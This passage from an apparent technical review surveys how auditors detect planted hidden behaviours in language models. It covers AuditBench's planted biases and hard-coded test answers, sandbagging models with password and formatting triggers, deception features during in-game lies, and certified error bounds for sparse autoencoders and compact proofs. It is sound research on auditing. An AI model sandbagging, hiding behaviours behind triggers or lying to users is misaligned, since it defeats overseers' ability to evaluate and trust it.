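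Three of the four teams found the objective, which gives an interval from 19 to 99 per cent for the success rate. Because all four were looking for the same objective, that rate applies only to how often similar teams would find it. It can't be used to estimate how many other objectives they would find.

The count also doesn't measure how much the sparse autoencoders helped. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes them as one of several techniques in the audit and says that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. Measuring the autoencoders' contribution would require running the same audit with and without them. A human team can't do both, because it knows the answer after the first attempt.

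Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison with an AI agent, which starts each audit afresh. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. They made four versions of each behaviour by planting it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then training the model not to confess with either a weaker or a stronger method. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each of the 56 models and submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent ran 16 such audits for each combination of model and tool.

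The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. Sparse autoencoders added little on any of the four versions. The agent succeeded in 58 per cent of runs with the best tool, which doesn't use the suspect model's internals. In that tool, a second model writes many varied openings, and the suspect model continues them as plain text.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features about AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools.

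In another case, the autoencoder supplied a good lead that the agent did not follow. The model that hard-coded answers to tests activated a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. Sensitivity therefore depends on the whole search, including whoever reads the features, and a more capable reader might raise it without any change to the surrogate.

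*AuditBench* gives only limited evidence about searches of surrogates, for two reasons. Its sparse autoencoder was trained on Llama before the behaviours were planted, so it may have had no features for whatever the planting added. The results also can't be used to estimate $f$, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always submitted ten guesses.

Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, tried to turn the first limitation into a method. They trained a small Gemma model to use answer hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its written reasoning. It scored 98 per cent with hints and 38 per cent without. They then applied cross-layer transcoders fitted to the model before this training, expecting them to reconstruct new computation badly. The reconstruction errors did point to new computation in layers 20 to 23, but the hint-specific part was about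 ten times smaller than the total change. The method could not distinguish that part from harmless changes of format, so it would probably raise an alarm after almost any extra training.

### A game with harmless decoys

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game put more weight on false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect *sandbagging*, where a model conceals its true abilities during an evaluation. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart.

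Cedar and Oak were subtle sandbaggers. Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless a password came before the prompt. Oak, made from the same base model, underperformed only on computer-security challenges, and only when its tool description was indented with the usual four spaces rather than two. The red team also gave two of the benign models odd habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages as it reasoned. The third benign model, Yew, was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

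In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. These were their probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

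In phase one, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three benign models. It wrote that Cedar, the sandbagger it missed, was the only model anyone should deploy. The point estimates are $s = 0.5$ and $f = 1$, which would make an accusation evidence that a model was benign. But with only two sandbaggers, the interval for $s$ runs from 1 to 99 per cent, and Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models. The blue team's stated probabilities are probably exaggerated too, because to win it had to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90 per cent.

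Fine-tuning (brief further training) on a single correct answer exposed Cedar in phase two by making its scores jump. The same fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score on the security challenges by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. Fine-tuning also raised some benign models' scores, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

The blue team did not use sparse autoencoders during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when they knew the answers, the researchers applied a ready-made autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active features had labels related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. One feature, for admitting that information might be incorrect, was more active in Cedar during evaluations than in ordinary chat, but its activity correlated only weakly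 with the amount of sandbagging.

On the same evaluations, the unmodified Llama's most active feature had a label about explaining why the assistant cannot fulfil an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. A blue team could easily have mistaken this for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remained divided over whether autoencoders would have helped, and they point out that success with hindsight is weak evidence that a blind search would succeed.

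### Deception features during lies

A search for deception might start with features that already have "deception" in their labels. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether such features are active while models lie. They gave ordinary models a reason to lie, without planting a deceptive mechanism in them.

The models played a party game in which one player is secretly the leader of a hostile faction. Each model was given an invented record of six rounds, was told it was the leader, and had to answer when the other players demanded to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once, with 2 to 30 trials run per model.

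DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at public sparse autoencoders for a Gemma model. The features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, as were those for political falsehoods and for misinformation in the news. Only one expected feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. A search that relied on the labels would have missed most of these lies, even though the transcript showed them.

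Turning down the labelled features didn't stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying about its side either. The researchers tried more than 100 features related to deception, and the model still lied even when they turned them down to the minimum. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some topics.

DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success in a second experiment, where they ignored the labels. On 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of feature activity separated responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. They take this as a sign that autoencoders can pick out misconduct even if the labels fail, but the separation may have had nothing to do with deception. The most discriminating features concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and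 code for executing trades, and those would distinguish making a trade from refusing whether or not anybody was deceived.

The paper calls its findings preliminary and doesn't count how many lies activated each feature, so it gives no figure for $s$. A model playing a liar in a game may also work differently from one that deceives its own user. Still, if a search based on deception labels finds nothing, that should count as only weak evidence of absence until someone has shown that the labeled features respond to lies.

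### High fidelity and a missed flaw

None of these tests reports how faithful the surrogate was. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured both fidelity and detection, on models much smaller than a language model. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, four kinds for each of two outcomes, and made three flawed copies of each model. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary value of a variable such as age.

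The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which could submit patient data and see only the predictions. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. Each time, it wrote a list of problems and a surrogate, which was a formula with a median of 128 terms. On average, the surrogates explained 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions ($R^2 = 0.976$). The auditor found the planted flaw in 23 of the 24 flawed models.

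| Kind of model | Mean fidelity of surrogates ($R^2$) | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 6 of 6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 6 of 6 |

The only miss was the smallest of the eight reversals, and it was in the kind of model with the most faithful surrogates. The risk factor, a disorder of spatial perception, had an average effect of 0.29 on the log-odds of death in the clean model, while the other reversed factors had effects of 0.44 to 1.75. One miss cannot establish a pattern, but the flaw's small size seems a more likely explanation than the surrogates' overall fidelity.

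The three audits of each model always agreed, so the missed flaw was missed three times. Counting 69 successes in 72 audits as independent would give an interval for $s$ of about 88 to 99 per cent. Liu and Yang instead use the effective sample size

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of audits, $m$ the number per model and $\rho$ the correlation between audits of the same model. With $\rho = 1$ this is $72/3 = 24$, and the interval widens to 80 to 99 per cent. The 16 runs per model in *AuditBench* need the same caution, since repeated runs say more about the agent's consistency than about how many different mechanisms it would find.

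The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models, so if any listed problem counted as a finding, the false-alarm rate $f$ would be about 88 per cent. Many of these reports were accurate in a sense, because models trained on real patients have small irregularities that nobody planted. Across all the models, 60 per cent of the reports that a program could check failed a test fixed in advance, mostly because the effect was real but too small or held only for some patients. About 15 per cent described something that the program could not find in the model at all.

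The figure of 23 out of 24 doesn't measure the sensitivity of a search through a surrogate, because nobody searched the formula for flaws. The auditor produced both the formula and the list of problems from the same queries. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script written by people who knew those kinds found all 24 flaws. Someone looking for a dangerous mechanism usually doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what the auditor would find without being told.

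### Are planted mechanisms easier to find?

This effort is useful only if searches find natural mechanisms about as often as planted ones, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations before and after such training in 33 models and found that the differences revealed what the training had been about, even on unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many aims, so its traces should, according to the paper, be much weaker and more spread out. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a behaviour.

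Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that most versions showed it about equally often, because a quirk that shows more often would be easier to find however it was planted.

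The versions still differed widely in how easily interpretability tools exposed them. Quirks that the researchers had worked into the model's original training data were often among the hardest to find. Quirks that a model had learned by training on another model's outputs were generally even harder. No other training method made quirks consistently easier or harder to find across quirks, tools and models, so there is no standard correction to apply to a measured sensitivity. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

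*AuditBench* supports the same conclusion. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest version of the models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest version, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with plain chat.

The ranking of methods can also change between test suites. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe their own planted behaviours, and they report the best results so far on *AuditBench*. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) ran the same add-on on seven other planted behaviours. It missed some of them entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own method detected all seven, which gives a lower limit of 59 per cent on its detection rate for behaviours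 like those seven. Neither method is a surrogate, but a surrogate's score could depend on the test suite just as much.

The most direct evidence on natural behaviours comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted and found their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

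Another language model then read each conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with access to sparse autoencoder features or either of two other tools that read activations, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. The tools' outputs usually included both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but rarely a statement that one caused the other. For natural language autoencoders, an explicit causal statement appeared for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

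This is a reason to be cautious about transfer, but the task changed as well as the behaviours. The predictor had to explain something already visible in the conversation, and the conversation itself gave strong clues. A tool that didn't help with this task could still help find something hidden.

In other ways, planted mechanisms might be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about whether to underperform. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to work out when and how, which would leave more to detect. In a practice round, a model trained on examples of following instructions to underperform sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. But Taylor and colleagues also warn that a real sandbagger might adapt to resist detection. Planted mechanisms can also be harder to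 find when researchers reuse a surrogate they trained before planting them, because a natural mechanism would already have been in the network during that training.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the standard way of planting behaviours makes them unusually easy to find, and that deliberate concealment can offset this. If planted behaviours are easier to find than real ones, poor results on them are a better guide to real audits than good results are. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which models follow a planted decision rule over ten named fields, relies on this argument. A method that struggles to recover a simple rule under favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

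### From planted cases to a real network

A measured sensitivity directly supports a claim about the search as tested. For example, a team that finds all ten planted mechanisms could say that its search, with the same surrogate, prompts and readers, finds at least 69 per cent of mechanisms of the same kind and strength, planted in the same way. To apply the figure to a natural mechanism, the team needs a further assumption, and it can state how that assumption affects the figure.

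Let $t$ be the probability that the search can find a natural mechanism as easily as a planted one. Suppose that otherwise it does no better than on a clean network. If $s_p$ is the sensitivity on planted cases, the sensitivity on natural ones is

$$s = t\,s_p + (1-t)f.$$

With $s_p = 0.69$, $f = 0.02$ and $t = 0.5$, $s$ falls to about 0.36. A clean result then lowers the probability of a mechanism from 5 per cent to 3.3 per cent, rather than to 1.6 per cent.

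Planting more mechanisms helps only up to a point. Even if the search found every planted mechanism in an unlimited number of trials, so that $s_p = 1$, a clean result would multiply the odds by $1-t$. For $t = 0.5$, the probability could not fall below about 2.6 per cent. The value of $t$ is a judgement, and people who doubt that planted mechanisms resemble natural ones will choose a low value.

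Researchers can make that judgement less arbitrary by planting each behaviour in several ways, including during the network's ordinary training, and reporting the sensitivity for each. If it is 90 per cent for one method and 30 per cent for another, a cautious reader would use 30 rather than the average of 60, which describes neither method. Researchers could also run the search blind on natural behaviours whose causes have already been established by other means. Karvonen and colleagues have released a large collection of such cases. Most are ordinary mistakes and quirks, so they would test how well a search finds natural mechanisms, but not whether it finds dangerous ones.

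## Turning a clean result into a guarantee

Researchers can measure how often a search misses mechanisms they have planted, but however many they plant, they can't prove that it never misses one. To certify that a network lacks a dangerous mechanism, they need a limit on the surrogate's error that holds for every input in a stated set. A limit on the average error isn't enough, because the error could still be large on rare inputs.

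### A bound for every input

Let $h_N(x)$ be the original network's harm score on input $x$, a number from 0 to 1 such as the probability that it gives a harmful answer, and let $h_S(x)$ be the surrogate's. A *uniform bound* $d$ over a set of inputs $X$ means that

$$|h_N(x)-h_S(x)|\le d \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

Suppose the surrogate never scores above 0.2 on $X$, and the network counts as safe if it stays below 0.5. With $d = 0.1$, the network can't score above 0.3, so the clean result certifies it on $X$. With $d = 0.4$, the network could reach 0.6, so the same result doesn't certify it, although the network may well be safe.

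The bound supports findings in the same way. If the surrogate scores 0.8 on some input and $d = 0.1$, the network must score at least 0.7 there, even without a test. With $d = 0.4$, it might score only 0.4. In general, a surrogate score below $0.5-d$ rules out harm on that input, a score above $0.5+d$ proves it, and a score in between leaves the question open. This removes the usual asymmetry between findings and clean results, although a clean result still takes more work, because researchers have to establish the surrogate's highest score over all of $X$, whereas a finding needs only one input.

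Such a bound is harder to get when researchers compare the surrogate's activations with the network's, as they usually do, because later layers can magnify a small difference. If activations differ by at most $\delta$ and the rest of the network can magnify that difference by a factor of up to $K$ in the harm score, then $d = K\delta$. An activation error of 0.01 gives $d = 0.1$ if $K$ is 10 and $d = 0.4$ if $K$ is 40. The bound also covers only what the score measures. A surrogate can match every output and still skip one of the network's internal steps. A bound on harmful answers can therefore certify that the network gives none on $X$, but not that a particular internal step is missing.

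Random samples can't supply a uniform bound, because they limit only how often the two models disagree on typical inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much this matters on small image-recognition networks. Their surrogates were circuits, meaning the original network with most of its parts fixed at zero. They removed parts one at a time and kept each removal only if the circuit's output stayed within a tolerance of the network's. One version checked this on sample images. The other used a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region. Here it had to prove that the network and the circuit, given the same input, could not differ in output by more than the tolerance anywhere in a small neighbourhood of the images.

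Many of the circuits that passed on samples failed in the surrounding neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 46.5 per cent stayed within the tolerance throughout, and on another dataset only 9.5 per cent did. All the verified circuits stayed within it by construction, and they were only slightly larger (about 19 parts instead of 16 on CIFAR-10). But finding a verified circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one. Hadad and colleagues accept that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

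### Surrogates that err in a known direction

A surrogate doesn't have to match the network closely if researchers know which way it errs. Program analysis, which works out what a program can do without running it on every input, has long used this idea.

An *over-approximation* covers everything the network can do on a set of inputs, and usually some things it can't. If it contains nothing harmful, the network does nothing harmful on those inputs. Any harmful behaviour it does contain may be a false alarm, because the network may be unable to produce it. An *under-approximation* covers only things the network does, but leaves some out, so any harmful behaviour it contains is real, but finding none doesn't rule harm out. Ordinary testing is an under-approximation, because it shows only what the network does on the tested inputs.

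An over-approximation has $s = 1$ in the odds formula, so a clean result multiplies the odds of harm by zero. An under-approximation has $f = 0$, so a single finding makes harm certain. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are neither, because they omit parts of the network's computation and add steps that the network doesn't perform.

The absolute-value network from Olah's toy model shows where the false alarms come from. With one input $x$ between −1 and 1, its output $y = \text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$ always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose any output above 1.5 would be harmful. The simplest over-approximation tracks only the range of each quantity. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so this method bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which includes harmful values. But the sum could reach 2 only if $x$ were both 1 and −1.

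A better method tracks how each term depends on $x$. On this range, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is within 0.25 of the line $0.5x+0.25$, and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is within 0.25 of $-0.5x+0.25$. Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and leaves 0.5, with a total error of at most 0.5. So $y$ must lie between 0 and 1, which is its true range, and the false alarm is gone. In larger networks the terms rarely cancel so neatly, and the errors usually grow from layer to layer.

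Researchers can turn an ordinary transcoder into an over-approximation by adding a proven error bound. If they prove that the transcoder's output is within $\delta$ of the MLP's in every coordinate, for every activation in some set, then the transcoder's output plus or minus $\delta$ includes every output the MLP can produce on that set. This bound is less precise than an error node, which gives the exact error on a single prompt, but it holds for the whole set.

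### Certifying a surrogate around one sentence

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute such a $\delta$ for sparse autoencoders and transcoders of real language models. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and in each chose a target word with many meanings. They paraphrased the text before that word and, for every paraphrase, recorded one layer's activations at the word. The set they study is the smallest box that contains all those activations, bounded by a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate.

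Before proving anything, they tested how stable the surrogates' features are within these boxes. They made paraphrases at three levels. The mildest replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced every content word before the target, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence. An automated attack then searched each box for the point that most changed the surrogate's 20 most active features. The overlap score compares the lists of top 20 features before and after this change. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the score in each surrogate's worst layer.

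| Network | Surrogate | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
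| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A score of 0.05 means that the lists share about two features out of 20. Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with a request asking how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features on "culture" have biological labels, such as mould growth and cellular processes. The box came from swaps like "somebody" for "someone". The attack found a point inside the box where all four biological features had dropped out of the top eight, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

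The test is stricter than one using only real paraphrases, because the attack could choose any point in the box, setting each coordinate separately, and that point need not correspond to any sentence. The network itself may also behave differently there, in which case a faithful surrogate's features should change. Stability alone doesn't make a surrogate good, since, as Ladner and Althoff point out, one that always showed the same harmless features would get a perfect overlap score.

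They therefore define faithfulness separately. A transcoder is *$\delta$-equivalent* to the network on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activations at one layer if

$$\max_j\,\bigl|\,\text{MLP}(H)_j-\text{TC}(H)_j\,\bigr|\le\delta \quad\text{for every } H \text{ in } \mathcal{H},$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates of the output. For a sparse autoencoder, the comparison is between $H$ and its reconstruction.

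#### How attack and verifier close in on the error

Ladner and Althoff usually can't compute the smallest valid $\delta$ exactly, so they bound it from below and above. An attack searches the box for the point with the largest error. If it finds an error of 3 (an invented figure), the smallest valid $\delta$ is at least 3. A verifier encloses the difference between the MLP and the transcoder with lines and error ranges, much as in the absolute-value example. If it proves the error never exceeds 8, the smallest valid $\delta$ is between 3 and 8. The search halves or doubles a guess for $\delta$ until it has one value the verifier can prove and one it can't, then narrows the interval between them. If the proof fails at 7, the error may still stay below 7, because the enclosure may be too loose.

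For feature overlap, the roles are reversed. An attack shows how far the overlap can fall, and the verifier guarantees that some features stay on the list by computing the lowest and highest value each feature can take in the box. If the list has two places and feature A ranges from 5 to 7, B from 3 to 6, C from 2 to 4 and D from 0 to 1, A always keeps its place because only B can reach A's lowest value. B has no guarantee because both A and C can exceed its lowest value.

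On GPT-2, these calculations gave a certified error for every layer. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, $\delta$ was typically below 1, about as much as the network's own activations vary under the same perturbations. The error grew in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff consider some of those surrogates too inaccurate to interpret meaningfully. The verifier's looseness can't explain this growth, because the errors the attack found also grew. Transcoders generally did worse than autoencoders, as expected, since their task is harder.

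The method also ran on a much wider surrogate, a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B that has 131,072 features and keeps 32 active. At layer 1, the median error was between 0.055 and 0.225 for boxes built from single synonyms. For boxes built from full rephrasings, it was between 0.19 and 1.9, and for nearly all the features the verifier could no longer determine whether they would be active.

#### Training a surrogate to be provable

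Ladner and Althoff then changed how the surrogate was trained. Ordinary training reduces a surrogate's error on particular activations. Their *verification-aware training* also reduces the size of the set of errors that the verifier can't rule out. When they retrained an existing sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 this way, the certified $\delta$ fell by about 90 per cent. The retrained surrogate was also easier to read, with about 14 active features on an unmodified sentence instead of 74.

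The median certified $\delta$ was still about 50, which is a loose guarantee. In the median test box, even the widest side extends only 0.69 in each direction from the centre, so an otherwise useless surrogate that always returned the centre would have an error of at most 0.69 there.

The size of the gain also depends on the box. In a separate experiment, Ladner and Althoff gave every box the same half-width in all coordinates.

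| Half-width of the box | Median certified $\delta$ before retraining | Median certified $\delta$ after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

In the smallest boxes, which are nearly single points, retraining made the guarantee almost three times worse. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the familiar trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness to altered ones. In the largest boxes, the guarantee improved but remained too loose to use.

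Retraining did little to stabilise the features. Of the 20 most active features on the original sentence, the verifier could guarantee only two or three throughout the box. Any of about 5,600 features could become active somewhere in a typical box, so the 14 that a reader sees on the sentence itself are a small fraction of those that might appear. Ladner and Althoff think the instability comes largely from the network, since its next-token prediction changes on 21 per cent of the single-synonym paraphrases. This is plausible, but while the certified error is this large, nobody can tell how much of the instability comes from the network and how much from the surrogate.

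### What stands between these certificates and a safety claim

A certificate for one layer applies only when the activations entering that layer stay inside its box. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box separately by running paraphrases through the network, and did not prove that activations outside the box can't reach the layer. To certify the whole network, they would have to show that every possible output of one block of layers fits inside the next block's box. They propose this as future work, and report that the boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging a box loosens the guarantee for that layer and can require larger boxes in later layers.

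Each box also surrounds the activations of one word in one sentence. It contains infinitely many points but covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts people might write, and a secret trigger phrase would almost certainly produce activations outside it. The networks are small as well. The largest has 2.6 billion parameters, and the retraining results come from GPT-2, which has 124 million.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a faithful surrogate may have no feature for something unsafe that the network represents, and this limitation would remain even if the error were tiny. Suppose the network adds a signal of size 0.02 to its activations whenever it detects that it is being tested. A surrogate with $\delta = 0.05$ could omit this signal or reproduce it through a combination of features with harmless labels. Ladner and Althoff suggest adding features if the error stays large despite training,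 because the surrogate may have too few.

Deception also usually takes more than one word. Barez and colleagues point out that most current circuit-tracing methods explain how a network produces a single token, and that behaviour unfolding over many tokens is still hard to summarise. A certificate for one position in one layer falls even further short of a claim about a whole conversation.

### Listing every feature and checking each one

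Small errors alone don't show which internal states would be dangerous. One proposal is to list all of the network's features and check each for safety. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes this as a way to approach claims such as "a model will never lie". Such claims concern the worst case on unfamiliar inputs, whereas machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution. A complete list would give researchers a finite set of features to check, which in some sense would cover everything the model could do. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and refers readers to a fuller version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

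Checking features one by one is attractive mostly because there are far fewer features than combinations of features. A network with only 100 features, each either on or off, would have about $10^{30}$ combinations, far too many to check. In real networks, the list of features would still be very long. Olah hopes that features will fall into families, such as neurons for a given token in a given language, so that people can understand many of them together. Other AI systems could also do the checking, but then the safety claim would depend on whether those systems are trustworthy. Olah worries that interpretability might then fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

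Checking features individually is enough only if harm can't come from a combination of harmless ones. In a bomb-making recipe, the chemicals, the quantities and the cooking instructions may each be harmless on their own. For a surrogate with 30 million features, checking every pair would take about 450 trillion checks, and a dangerous combination might involve more than two features.

The proposal also requires the list of features to be complete. Some features are too rare for current methods to extract, though more training data and larger surrogates might help. Even a complete list would not be enough, because the proposal also assumes that the features account for everything the network computes.

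Researchers have good evidence that networks represent many properties as directions in activation space. This doesn't show that networks represent everything this way, or that a person could understand each direction on its own. Critics of the proposal give examples of systems that do things without representing them anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it. The program holds a value for the chosen move, but it may have no state that represents the reason. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to reproduce as much as possible, but nothing inside them represents that aim.

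A language model could mislead people in a similar way. Suppose it has learned to agree with the user, to leave out caveats when the user seems impatient, and to sound confident. An inspector might judge each habit harmless, but together they could leave an impatient user believing something false, even if the network has no feature for an intention to mislead. In that case, a larger surrogate wouldn't reveal one either.

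Other parts of a computation may have features that nobody can label in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't describe anything in the input or the output. Someone who saw only the texts that activate such a feature would struggle to tell what it was for, and couldn't judge whether it was safe without understanding the procedure that uses it.

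This objection applies to guarantees but not to existence claims, for which one confirmed mechanism is enough. A guarantee needs some way to check that the features account for the whole computation. A small uniform error bound is only a partial check, because it limits how large the omitted part of the activations can be but doesn't constrain what the included features do together.

### Proofs that assume the worst about the unexplained part

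*Compact proofs* use an explanation of the network without relying on it to be true. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. A researcher works out how the network performs a task, then uses that explanation to simplify a proof about the original network's weights. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes that the missing part takes whatever value would hurt performance most. A poor explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but never makes it false. With an ordinary surrogate, a poor copy of the network can produce a clean result that looks just like one from a good copy.

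Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each model received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. According to the explanation, the network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number it attends to.

There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the simplest proof is to run the network on all of them. A shorter proof checks only certain simpler sequences that contain at most three different numbers. If one of these networks is right on those, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation to avoid checking even the simpler sequences one by one.

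| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The network is equally accurate in every row. The second proof needs about 4 million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses almost 30 points because it assumes the worst about everything the explanation omits. The last two rows differ in how they handle a sum of two terms that depend on the same number. The cruder method takes the worst case of each term separately, which is the mistake that produced the false alarm in the absolute-value example.

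The loss shrinks as the explanation becomes more accurate. Some of the proofs treat attention as if it depended only on a single direction, the one for the size of the number. This approximation is close for all the networks but closer for some, and proofs of the same length tended to give tighter guarantees for those. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any method, by how tight a guarantee each one gives and how much computation the proof takes.

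Even the second row falls well short of proving absence. A certified accuracy of 95.3 per cent allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a secret trigger for a dangerous mechanism could be among them. To rule that out, the proof would have to bound the worst case instead of the average and show that the network never fails. The researchers would also need a definition of failure that a computer can evaluate. Such a definition is easy to write for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for deception.

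#### How small errors compound

According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle to scaling up is errors with no known structure. The matrix that determines where the network attends is a product of several smaller matrices. When they approximated the product directly, the error was small. When they approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the final guarantee was worthless. The errors mostly didn't reinforce one another, but Gross and colleagues had no short proof of this. They suspect that there is often no short explanation, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about the typical case.

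*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) ran into the same problem when it tried to automate the method. People had written all the earlier proofs by hand, one task at a time. The paper describes how to derive a proof from a *crosscoder*, a surrogate that uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest possible gap between the network's activations at layer $l$ and the crosscoder's version of them. Then

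$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference, and $\tau_l$ is the new error that arises when the layer acts on the crosscoder's version. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.01 (invented figures), the bound after twelve layers is about 41. If the errors merely added up, it would be 0.12.

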